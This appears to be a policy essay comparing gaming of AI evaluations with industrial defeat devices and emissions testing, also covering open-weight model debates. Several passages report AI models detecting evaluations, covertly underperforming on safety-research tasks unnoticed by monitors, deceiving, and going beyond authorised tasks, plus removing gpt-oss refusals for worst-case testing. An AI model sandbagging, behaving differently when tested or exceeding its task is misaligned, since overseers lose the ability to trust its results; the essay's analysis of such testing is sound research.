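OpenAI did not have that freedom, since ARC Prize ran the tests and published the unflattering scores on launch day. Anyone who pays for access to a model can also test it independently. Developers so have much less control over public capability tests than carmakers had over the old fuel test, but they have much more control over tests that need internal records, unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

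### Ferrara's definition

Ferrara argues that many of these problems are defeat devices. Under the proposed definition, a model has one if it meets three conditions:

- **Discriminator.** Some measurable property of the inputs is more common in the evaluation than in use, or less common.
- **Concealed swap.** The model behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
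- **Gap.** On the stated criterion, the model does better in the evaluation than in use.

Volkswagen's software meets all three conditions, and the definition is useful because it does not require proof of intent. The conditions can also be tested, at least in principle, by varying one input feature at a time and checking whether the behaviour changes.

The Maverick case fits the definition less well than Ferrara suggests. Ferrara treats LMArena's connection to the experimental variant as the discriminator between testing and ordinary use. But Volkswagen sold one car that behaved in two ways, while Meta had two models, neither of which needed to detect a test. The definition works only if "the model" means everything that Meta offered under the Maverick name. Calling the case specimen selection is simpler and suggests a simpler remedy, which is to test the model that people will get.

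Benchmark contamination is a harder case. It happens when a model has seen a test's questions during training and so partly remembers the answers. Ferrara counts it as a defeat device with an implicit discriminator. It formally fits, because the discriminating property is whether a question appeared in the training data, the model answers such questions better, nobody has declared this, and the score rises.

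Read literally, the three conditions also cover tests that are merely unrepresentative. Suppose a benchmark's questions are shorter than the ones users ask, and a model handles short questions better. Length is a measurable property, the model's behaviour depends on it, and the model scores higher in the evaluation. If nobody has mentioned length, all three conditions hold. Ferrara intends to exclude such cases on the grounds that no property of the input triggers the change in behaviour, but almost any difference between two sets of inputs involves some property that does.

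A contaminated model gets an inflated test score because it was trained on the test questions, but unlike Volkswagen's cars, it still performs as well as it can in ordinary use. Testing it on new questions would reveal the problem. The same check would not catch a model that detects the style of a test and behaves differently in response.

Models can learn to recognise tests without anyone designing them to. In Ferrara's later study of eight open-weight models, all eight detected evaluations at rates well above chance, though only some of their behaviour changed as a result.

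### How long gaming could stay hidden

Outsiders noticed the Maverick variant within days, because they could download the released model and compare it with the variant. The private testing took longer to document. Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of contests from the website over three months, and LeCun's admission came about nine months after the release. All of this still came out much faster than Volkswagen's software, which went undetected for years. The claim that detection is unlikely or slow is therefore mostly wrong for ordinary capabilities.

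Gaming the tests is much more plausible when the harm is rare and catastrophic. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every kilometre, so researchers needed only three cars and portable equipment to find a discrepancy between test and road emissions. Ordinary use of a model that might one day help somebody cause a disaster produces no comparable evidence.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example that shows the difficulty. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, which is equally likely to be trustworthy or not. An untrustworthy one would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes every test, the odds that it is untrustworthy fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this reasoning naive, because it assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Even if it does, the conclusion depends on how often an untrustworthy model fails:

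| Chance of failure per use | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 1 |

In the bottom two rows, passing the tests is almost no evidence of safety. A company can learn from the first few failures and repair the model if each is a small bug, but if a failure is a catastrophe, the equivalent of a road test would be to release the model and wait for one. Until a catastrophe happened, a developer that had gamed its safety test could have the same clean record as one that had passed honestly.

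Near misses and signs of misuse can partly replace a road test, but the developer holds most of those records. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's conclusion from such records that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (pursuing aims that nobody intended) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

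METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This does not show that Anthropic was gaming anything, and a company can have good security reasons to withhold examples. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and could not have known it.

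The review is also evidence on the other side, because Anthropic let an outside group see the withheld examples and publish a critical verdict. Arconic, by contrast, ignored repeated written requests for new information about its panels. An auditor with the access Anthropic gave can help outsiders learn of a problem sooner, but only if the developer keeps granting access or the law requires it.

### What a developer would lose

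Legal penalties for AI developers are small so far. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is $10 billion a quarter, so it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Volkswagen's American settlements and penalties totaled about $21.5 billion, which OpenAI would need more than six months to take in.

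The comparison only indicates scale, because revenue isn't profit. OpenAI reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. The New York law also creates no approval test to game, so its fines punish failures to publish and report. A government that did create one would probably set higher fines, and they would have to be much higher. If launching a month early were worth $100 million (an invented figure) and the chance of detection were 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter a firm that cared only about money.

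However, developers also risk suspensions and lawsuits. A government can suspend a model, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and losing nearly three weeks of sales of a leading product may well cost more than any fine under current law. People harmed by a model can sue, and internal messages about a rigged safety test would help their case. But a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms.

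Customers deter some kinds of gaming more than others. A business that buys access to a model can try it on its own work in an afternoon and switch to a competitor if it performs poorly. That should discourage developers from exaggerating what their models can do. Meta's reputation, for example, suffered when the downloadable version of Maverick turned out to be mediocre.

An overstated safety claim is different because it may harm people who never bought the product. If a developer games a misuse test to release a powerful model early, its customers still get what they paid for.

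Some safety problems do hurt the customer, such as an AI agent going beyond the task it was given. OpenAI presented its progress on this problem as a selling point when it announced GPT-6 Astra. In a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers have good reason to punish a developer that misreports a figure like that, but much less reason to care how well a model resists other people's attempts to misuse it.

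### The launch that OpenAI called off

AI developers do not always game tests that stand in their way. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, though it had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

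No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The company wrote the standard and ran the tests, and it could have lowered the standard or reworded the questions without outsiders noticing. Its decision to hold the model back is strong evidence that AI developers don't always give in to commercial pressure.

This case is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would behave under a formal approval test. A model that deceives its users and strays from its tasks is also a worse product, so the company's safety and sales incentives partly aligned. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder case would be a model that customers liked, that failed only because it endangered other people, and that had no replacement due within weeks.

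Developers have also published findings that make their products look bad. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, did worse work without disclosing it when a task was framed as safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on these tasks, compared with about 16% on matching tasks framed as capabilities research, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. OpenAI published this failure of its model and its monitoring, whereas Arconic kept its bad fire test from its certifier. The paper is a better example than the 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which flattered the model that OpenAI was launching.

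AI developers have published unfavourable findings about their own models, though outsiders cannot count the findings they withheld. This candour probably reflects what some of the people in charge believe, as well as a wish to look trustworthy. But it dates from a time when an unfavourable result rarely stopped a developer from selling a model. Among carmakers, the gap between official fuel figures and real-world fuel use grew mainly after governments had tied taxes and limits to the official figures.

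## Whether advocates of open-weight models face the same incentives

Many people who want looser rules for AI have no model of their own to test. Advocates of open-weight models include companies that publish them, firms that build on them, academic researchers and civil-society groups. All of them would gain something from looser rules, but only the companies that publish models are in the position of a carmaker seeking approval.

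In July 2026, advocates of open-weight models faced a common threat. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, warned against "premature restrictions". More than 270 companies and organisations signed it before Microsoft closed the list.

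### What each group gains

A company that gives its model away can still profit from it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions within days of unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). When Moonshot published the weights later that month, other companies could run K3 on their own machines and serve users Moonshot couldn't. If the release had required passing a test, Moonshot would have had an obvious reason to want to pass.

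Firms that build on open models want low prices and a choice of supplier. The letter's signatories say that open weights let them use advanced models without training one from scratch, paying top prices for every task or depending on a single provider. Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, also sell the chips or cloud computing that others need to run the models. These firms would benefit if somebody else's model passed a test it should have failed, but they don't submit the model for testing or control the evidence.

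Researchers want models whose inner workings they can study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Some of the same people also study the dangers of open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

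Civil-society groups disagree about open-weight models. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, complained in 2025 that although about as many laboratories release good models in the United States as in China, many of the American models are smaller and have more restrictive licences. The European think tank CFG wants special rules for open-weight models, partly because thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate (*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*). Such groups mostly gain a policy they believe in, though some may also depend on donors with a commercial interest.

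### Arguing about the test

In August 2026 the US government was drawing up a voluntary review of advanced AI models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The exemption was more useful to supporters of open models than a good test result. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. MacCarthy opposes banning open models but thinks the campaign went too far, because the reasons for reviewing closed models apply to open ones too.

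A developer that is exempt from a test has no reason to game it. Campaigning for the exemption is advocacy, like the European carmakers' lobbying over plug-in hybrids, and officials can hear the other side before they decide. It would become deception if a company had test results showing that its model was dangerous and told officials that no such evidence existed. None of the reports about the 2026 campaign describes a company doing this.

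The public can't check how the exemption works. The government finalised the review's rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that large companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the government later extended the review to open models, the large companies would already know what it measures.

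### Testing a model that users will change

Users of a closed model get the version its developer tests and runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and can sometimes remove its safeguards within minutes, as MacCarthy notes. So a test of the released version may reveal very little about the version an attacker would use.

OpenAI dealt with this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that other developers had usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's researchers instead altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so that it no longer refused, and trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars'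 worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

The researchers compared them with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

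| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss model |
|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version scored about 0% because it refused |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Practical biological knowledge | One percentage point above o3 |
| External biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
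| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with no clear gain from the extra training |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | No successes without hints, for any model |

On the written questions, testing only the released version would have made the model look harmless, but the altered version did better than the experts. It did not beat o3 overall, though, and on most of the biology tests an existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model stayed below the High level in both biology and hacking (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)).

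OpenAI chose harder test conditions for its own product, though no regulator required it to. Some of the design choices also worked against its interest. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. On the other hand, they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

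METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including at least part of each of the six METR considered most urgent.

OpenAI's test of the altered gpt-oss was tougher than an ordinary one, but METR was still unhappy about the pass mark. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. The omission mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, leaving only the test of finding mistakes in protocols. Outsiders could see that the altered gpt-oss scored below the experts on that test, but not how much weight OpenAI gave the result.

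### Safeguards that are supposed to last

A developer could avoid much of this problem if its safeguards survived further training. Researchers call this tamper resistance and often measure it by how many steps of hostile training the safeguards withstand. Each step changes the model's weights slightly.

Papers that propose a new defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

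Nobody has to cheat to produce such a figure. The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test it against, and they tend to think of the ones it was built to stop. A regulator that accepted their figure would repeat the mistake of the old European fuel test, which tested cars only in conditions their makers could prepare for. Companies would also have a much stronger incentive to choose easy attacks if they could publish a model as soon as somebody certified its safeguards as tamper-resistant.

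Two obvious improvements are to use the same attacks on every model and to use stronger attacks. *TamperBench* puts 21 open-weight models through the same nine attacks, so the results are comparable, although developers could eventually prepare for those nine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares the length of the attacks in earlier studies, then tests its own models, which were trained on filtered data, with more hostile training than any of those studies used. This test is much more demanding, but it still covers only the attacks that somebody thought of.

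OpenAI's results are a reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on half as much biological data as o4-mini, a comparable closed model, yet the two models did about equally well on biology when neither refused. Halving the data is a milder measure than trying to remove the dangerous parts, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

Academic researchers come closest to the position of a manufacturer when they develop defences for open-weight models. They do not sell the model, but their careers can depend on how well their defence scores.

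### Compared with what?

Much of the argument about open models concerns marginal risk, the amount of danger that a new model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines, including what people can do unaided, the models of an earlier year and a competitor's current model. The choice can decide the answer. Suppose that users of a new open-weight model succeed at some dangerous task 60% of the time (all the figures in this table are invented):

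| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10% | 50 points |
| The best model of 2023 | 20% | 40 points |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards on | 30% | 30 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 55% | 5 points |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards off | 70% | None |

Every row could be accurate, but someone who wants to publish the model will prefer the last two, and someone who wants to prevent its publication will prefer the first.

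The difference between the two closed baselines has already come up in practice. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. But TechInformed reports that the institutes had switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it does not show how much K3 adds to what a criminal can already get, because the criminal would first have to get past the closed models' safeguards.

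A baseline of other current models rises with every release, so it has the same weakness as a capability rule tied to the best public model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to compare an open model only with earlier open models. Wallace and colleagues, whose study relied partly on such a comparison, agree that developers should also look at absolute risk.

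An alternative is to fix the baseline at, say, the technology of 2023. This would stop the drift, but it would eventually attribute to each new model risks that older ones had already created. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. Reporting risk against both takes little extra work once a developer has run the tests, and makes it harder to choose the more convenient figure.

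Advocates of openness are not the only ones who use a favourable baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic and OpenAI, consider what competitors have released. Both companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same ability without them. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline asking for looser safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They add that a company may misjudge its rival's model, and that some risks grow with the number of users.

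### Easier to inspect, impossible to recall

Outsiders can test an open-weight model for as long as they like without the developer's permission. Anzen Research, an independent auditor, examined Kimi K3 after its release and published all the logs and settings from the audit. It found that the model detected it was being tested almost every time, and that some of its own refusal figures reflected the hosting company's filters as well as the model. Testers can avoid this confusion by running the weights directly.

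This should make gaming riskier for a company that publishes weights, as Meta found with Llama 4 Maverick. However, unlike Volkswagen's software, a language model has no line of code that a researcher can recognise as a test detector. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so few outsiders have the machines to run it in full.

Finding the problem is also less useful when nobody can withdraw the product. The letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that checks before release therefore matter more.

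Suppose a model that should have failed its test does 10 units of harm a month. If the model is closed and outsiders take six months to discover the mistake, the developer can switch it off after 60 units. If its weights are open, outsiders might discover the mistake after only one month, but the harm continues until defences are ready. If that takes two years, the total is 240 units. Early discovery helps only if it speeds up the defences, which would have to be ready within six months of the model's release to bring the total down to the closed model's 60.

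MacCarthy argues that governments could still make Hugging Face and the big cloud companies stop offering a dangerous model, which would put it out of reach of most ordinary users. He also quotes the journalist Tony Peng's reply that copies spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mainly stop the law-abiding. Both can be right, because removing a model from the main platforms would limit casual use much more than it would hinder a determined attacker.

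Suspension cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales, but it is a weaker threat once a model's weights are public. A regulator could still fine the company or delay its next model. Compared with the developer of a closed model, a company that publishes weights is more likely to be caught gaming a test but may lose less when it is, even though the risk to the public is greater.

### Who gains from restricting open models

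Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain from restrictions on free competitors. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, and businesses pay premium prices for its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A free model that did the same work would threaten those prices. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms.

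In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He fears that in biology an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence against it takes years.

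Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. According to Axios, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the state to sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wants more than protection from rivals, although it can afford such tests more easily than a small company.

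Even identical rules could favour closed models. Suppose a regulator tests two equally capable models, each in the form an attacker could obtain. The open model fails because an attacker can remove its safeguards, while the closed model keeps its safeguards and passes. This result is fair only if attackers can't get round the closed model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers partly got round Fable 5's, so a regulator would need to attack the closed model as hard as the open one.

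Amodei also wants the government to act against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That would protect Anthropic's models from imitators. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds this complaint hard to understand, coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It adds that Anthropic, which sells to the US government and military, is objecting to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm says this may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument. Amodei argues that authoritarian governments could use such models for repression or military dominance.

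OpenAI has taken both sides in the debate over open weights. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open models, and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism". But OpenAI also publishes open weights, told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, and later signed Microsoft's letter (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

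Supporters of restriction can also choose a standard that no model will ever meet. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer controlled access first, and to publish weights only once they have "a sufficient level of confidence" in their management of the risks. Caution is sensible because publication is irreversible, but a cautious official could keep calling that confidence insufficient forever, and a developer in a hurry could call it sufficient almost immediately.

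A precise standard can also be impossible to meet. If a rule required proof that no amount of further training could make a model dangerous, no capable model could satisfy it with the tamper resistance available today. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level, so a ban on open models at that level could in time cover nearly all of them. Someone who believes such models are too dangerous to publish can honestly defend that outcome, but should call the rule a ban rather than a test.

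One way to tell a strict test from a disguised ban is to ask its supporters in advance what result would change their minds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, which at least makes approval possible. It is also useful to ask advocates of openness the same question, since some may be unable to name a result that would persuade them to keep a model closed.

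### Which groups the analogy fits

Companies that publish weights are in a similar position to carmakers and insulation makers, because they supply the model, can choose which version to test and gain from a pass. Such a company may still choose the harder test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The comparison fits closed developers at least as well when their own models are being tested. Closed developers may also publish evaluations of their rivals' models, and can then choose an unflattering baseline.

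Firms that only build on open models are more like the car buyers in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, who can be better off when a manufacturer games the rule but take no part in the gaming. Researchers resemble manufacturers only when they supply evidence that a release depends on, such as a claim of tamper resistance. The analogy mostly fails for civil-society groups on either side. They can be wrong, partisan or too close to their donors, but they have no test result to inflate, and a regulator can deal with their arguments by checking them.

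## Which test designs have reduced gaming

To reduce gaming, regulators have measured products in ordinary use, varied the date of the measurement, taken the choice of tester away from firms and kept parts of the test secret. The evidence is strongest for measurement in ordinary use. Europe introduced it for diesel cars without changing the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), and researchers measured exhaust on the road before and after the change.

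### Europe's road test

Since September 2017, carmakers have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test to get a new model approved in the EU. A year later the requirement covered every new car. Engineers attach portable equipment to the exhaust, and Britain's Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit describes a drive of one and a half to two hours in normal daytime traffic, through towns and countryside and on motorways. The rules prescribe no single route, so software like Volkswagen's has no known speed schedule to recognise.

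The road test still covers only some driving conditions, which Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019) list in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions*. For a trip to be valid, the temperature must be between −7 and 35 °C and the altitude below 1,300 metres. The route may climb no more than 1,200 metres per 100 kilometres, and the driver may not accelerate too hard too often.

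There is also a tolerance. The laboratory limit for a diesel car is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the EU multiplies the limit by a "conformity factor". DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks* gives the successive values:

| Stage | Factor | Limit on the road, mg/km |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| New models from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
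| Euro 6e rules, adopted in 2022 | 1.10 | 88 |

Measurement error explains only part of the extra 110% that the original factor allowed in 2017. The 1.43 factor represented full compliance plus a 43% margin for equipment error, so most of the 110% was a concession to carmakers. T&E's *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’* blames that concession on pressure from EU governments. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to introduce the factors by itself, but it did not decide whether they were technically necessary.

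In "extended" conditions, such as freezing weather or altitudes above 700 metres, testers also divide the measured emissions by 1.6. In 2017 a car could therefore pass while emitting 268 milligrams per kilometre throughout such a trip, more than three times the laboratory limit of 80 (80 × 2.1 × 1.6 is just under 269).

### What happened to emissions

ICCT's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* forecast that new diesels might still emit three or more times the laboratory limit under the road-test rules, but that random spot checks and a wider range of driving conditions could reduce this to 1.2 times the limit.

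New cars did much better than the more pessimistic forecast. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (*On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, 2025) followed vehicles on Slovenian roads in an instrumented car in 2011, 2017 and 2023, and sampled each vehicle's exhaust for about 90 seconds. Diesel cars approved under the road test had median NOx emissions per kilogram of fuel 86% lower than the last diesel cars approved without it. For a car that burns 5 litres per 100 kilometres, that is a fall from roughly 300 to 40 milligrams per kilometre.

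Both groups of cars faced the same laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, so a lower limit cannot explain the sharp fall in emissions when the test changed. Earlier rules had lowered the limit several times, but the dirtiest quarter of diesel cars showed no significant improvement on the road.

The Slovenian sample was small, with 256 vehicles of all kinds in 2023, but roadside instruments across Europe recorded the same improvement between 2013 and 2023, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025). The road test's share of the improvement is less certain, because Europe introduced a new laboratory test at the same time and carmakers had just watched Volkswagen pay billions.

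The road test seems to have mattered a great deal, judging by the hardware manufacturers now fit. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the test had forced them to install effective exhaust treatment, including the urea systems that some had avoided or underused. The ICCT estimates that such a system costs roughly $800 for a two-litre car. All new diesels now have one, according to heise's *Ten years of the diesel scandal*, although far fewer people buy diesels. Their market share in Europe had fallen to 12.4% by the first half of 2025, which heise attributes to lost credibility and driving bans.

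The test also costs money. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), the European Commission accepted that the test could be a significant burden for small manufacturers, out of proportion to the environmental benefit.

### What carmakers did at the edges

Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues took three diesels approved under the road test and drove them in Italy. On trips that met the test's rules, all three stayed below 168 milligrams, the limit with the tolerance included, though a Ford Focus, at 119, would have failed without the tolerance. When the drivers accelerated harder, still within Italian traffic law, the median rose to 318. A Škoda Superb that had never had to pass a road test emitted only 40 when driven the same way, so hard acceleration does not have to cause high emissions.

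The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's laboratory, found something similar in a larger programme. Its *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests of 2023, but some cars emitted much more outside the standard conditions. One diesel, for example, stopped recirculating its exhaust at high altitude. National authorities had checked these emission-control strategies and, in principle, approved them.

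A gap remains between the test and some kinds of driving, but it now affects hard acceleration and mountain roads more than the daily commute. A regulator could narrow the gap further by widening the test conditions again.

A new approval test does not fix products already on sale. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million cars with suspected defeat devices are still on the road in the EU and Britain. The estimate is based on emissions rather than inspection of the cars' software, and it depends on the emissions threshold ICCT uses for suspicion. *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) set that threshold and found that 77% to 85% of official tests on the older cars exceeded it. Recalls have been uneven, and authorities have not retested many of the cars they recalled.

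### Changing one condition at a time

A road test can show that a car emits too much without showing why. *Catching defeat devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find the cause. Investigators choose a suspicious model, for instance from roadside measurements, and use cheap sensors to confirm that it passes in the laboratory but emits too much on the road. They then fit better instruments, kept separate from the car's own computer where possible, in case the computer reacts to them. On the road, they move step by step from normal driving towards the official test conditions, and in the laboratory they move from the official conditions towards normal driving. Ideally they change one condition at a time, so that a jump in emissions points to the change that triggered it.

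They tried this on two versions of the Mercedes C-Class diesel:

| Test | NOx, relative to the limit |
|---|---|
| Official laboratory test, cold engine, 23 °C | 0.85 times |
| The same, air conditioning on | 1.5 times |
| The same as the official test, but warm engine | 2.6 times |
| Official speed schedule on a track, warm engine, 16 °C | 3.3 times |
| Valid road-test trip, 7 to 15 °C | 5.3 times |
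| Normal driving, 2 to 7 °C | 8.3 times |
| City schedule in the laboratory, warm engine, 0 °C | 20 times |

The warm-start test is the most revealing. A catalyst works badly until it heats up, so a car that starts warm should emit less. In American tests, diesels that started warm emitted on average only 15% as much as they did from cold. The Mercedes emitted three times as much warm as it did cold. Bernard and colleagues call the strategies suspected defeat devices. Outsiders can't confirm the suspicion, because only an authority can make the manufacturer explain itself, and a court might accept the explanation.

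Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018), in *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, turn the idea into a definition. Let i be the inputs in an official test, such as speed over time, and o the emissions that result. For any other inputs i′, with emissions o′, clean software has to satisfy

if distance(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then distance(o, o′) ≤ κₒ.

A small change in driving must not cause a large change in emissions. A 2013 Volkswagen Sharan failed this requirement badly. When it was driven 5 kilometres an hour slower than the old European test schedule, its test mode switched off in under three minutes.

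Somebody has to choose the two thresholds, and the definition doesn't cover driving that differs from the test by more than κᵢ. A maker could satisfy it with software that reduces the controls gradually as conditions move away from the test. The method is also slow and expensive, so Bernard and colleagues recommend screening cars first. American regulators keep the details of their own road tests secret so that makers can't prepare for them.

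### Unpredictable dates

Floating dates and daily averages made it more expensive for banks to dress up their balance sheets. The best measurement of the effect of a known schedule comes from air pollution. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) studied American monitoring sites that sample airborne particles every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. A county that exceeds the national standard faces stricter factory rules and can lose federal road funding.

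Zou used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The difference was over 7% when a county had recently come close to the limit, and nearly zero when the same county had recently had clean air. The difference disappeared when a monitoring site closed, and sites that sampled every day showed no six-day pattern. These results together would be hard to explain by weather or chance.

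Local officials seem to have taken part in the gaming. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less.

A 7% gap can matter near a threshold. At the time, one limit was an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county's true average was 15.5 and monitored days were always 7% cleaner, the monitor would record an average of 14.4 and the county would pass. This is only an illustration, because satellite readings don't translate exactly into ground-level readings.

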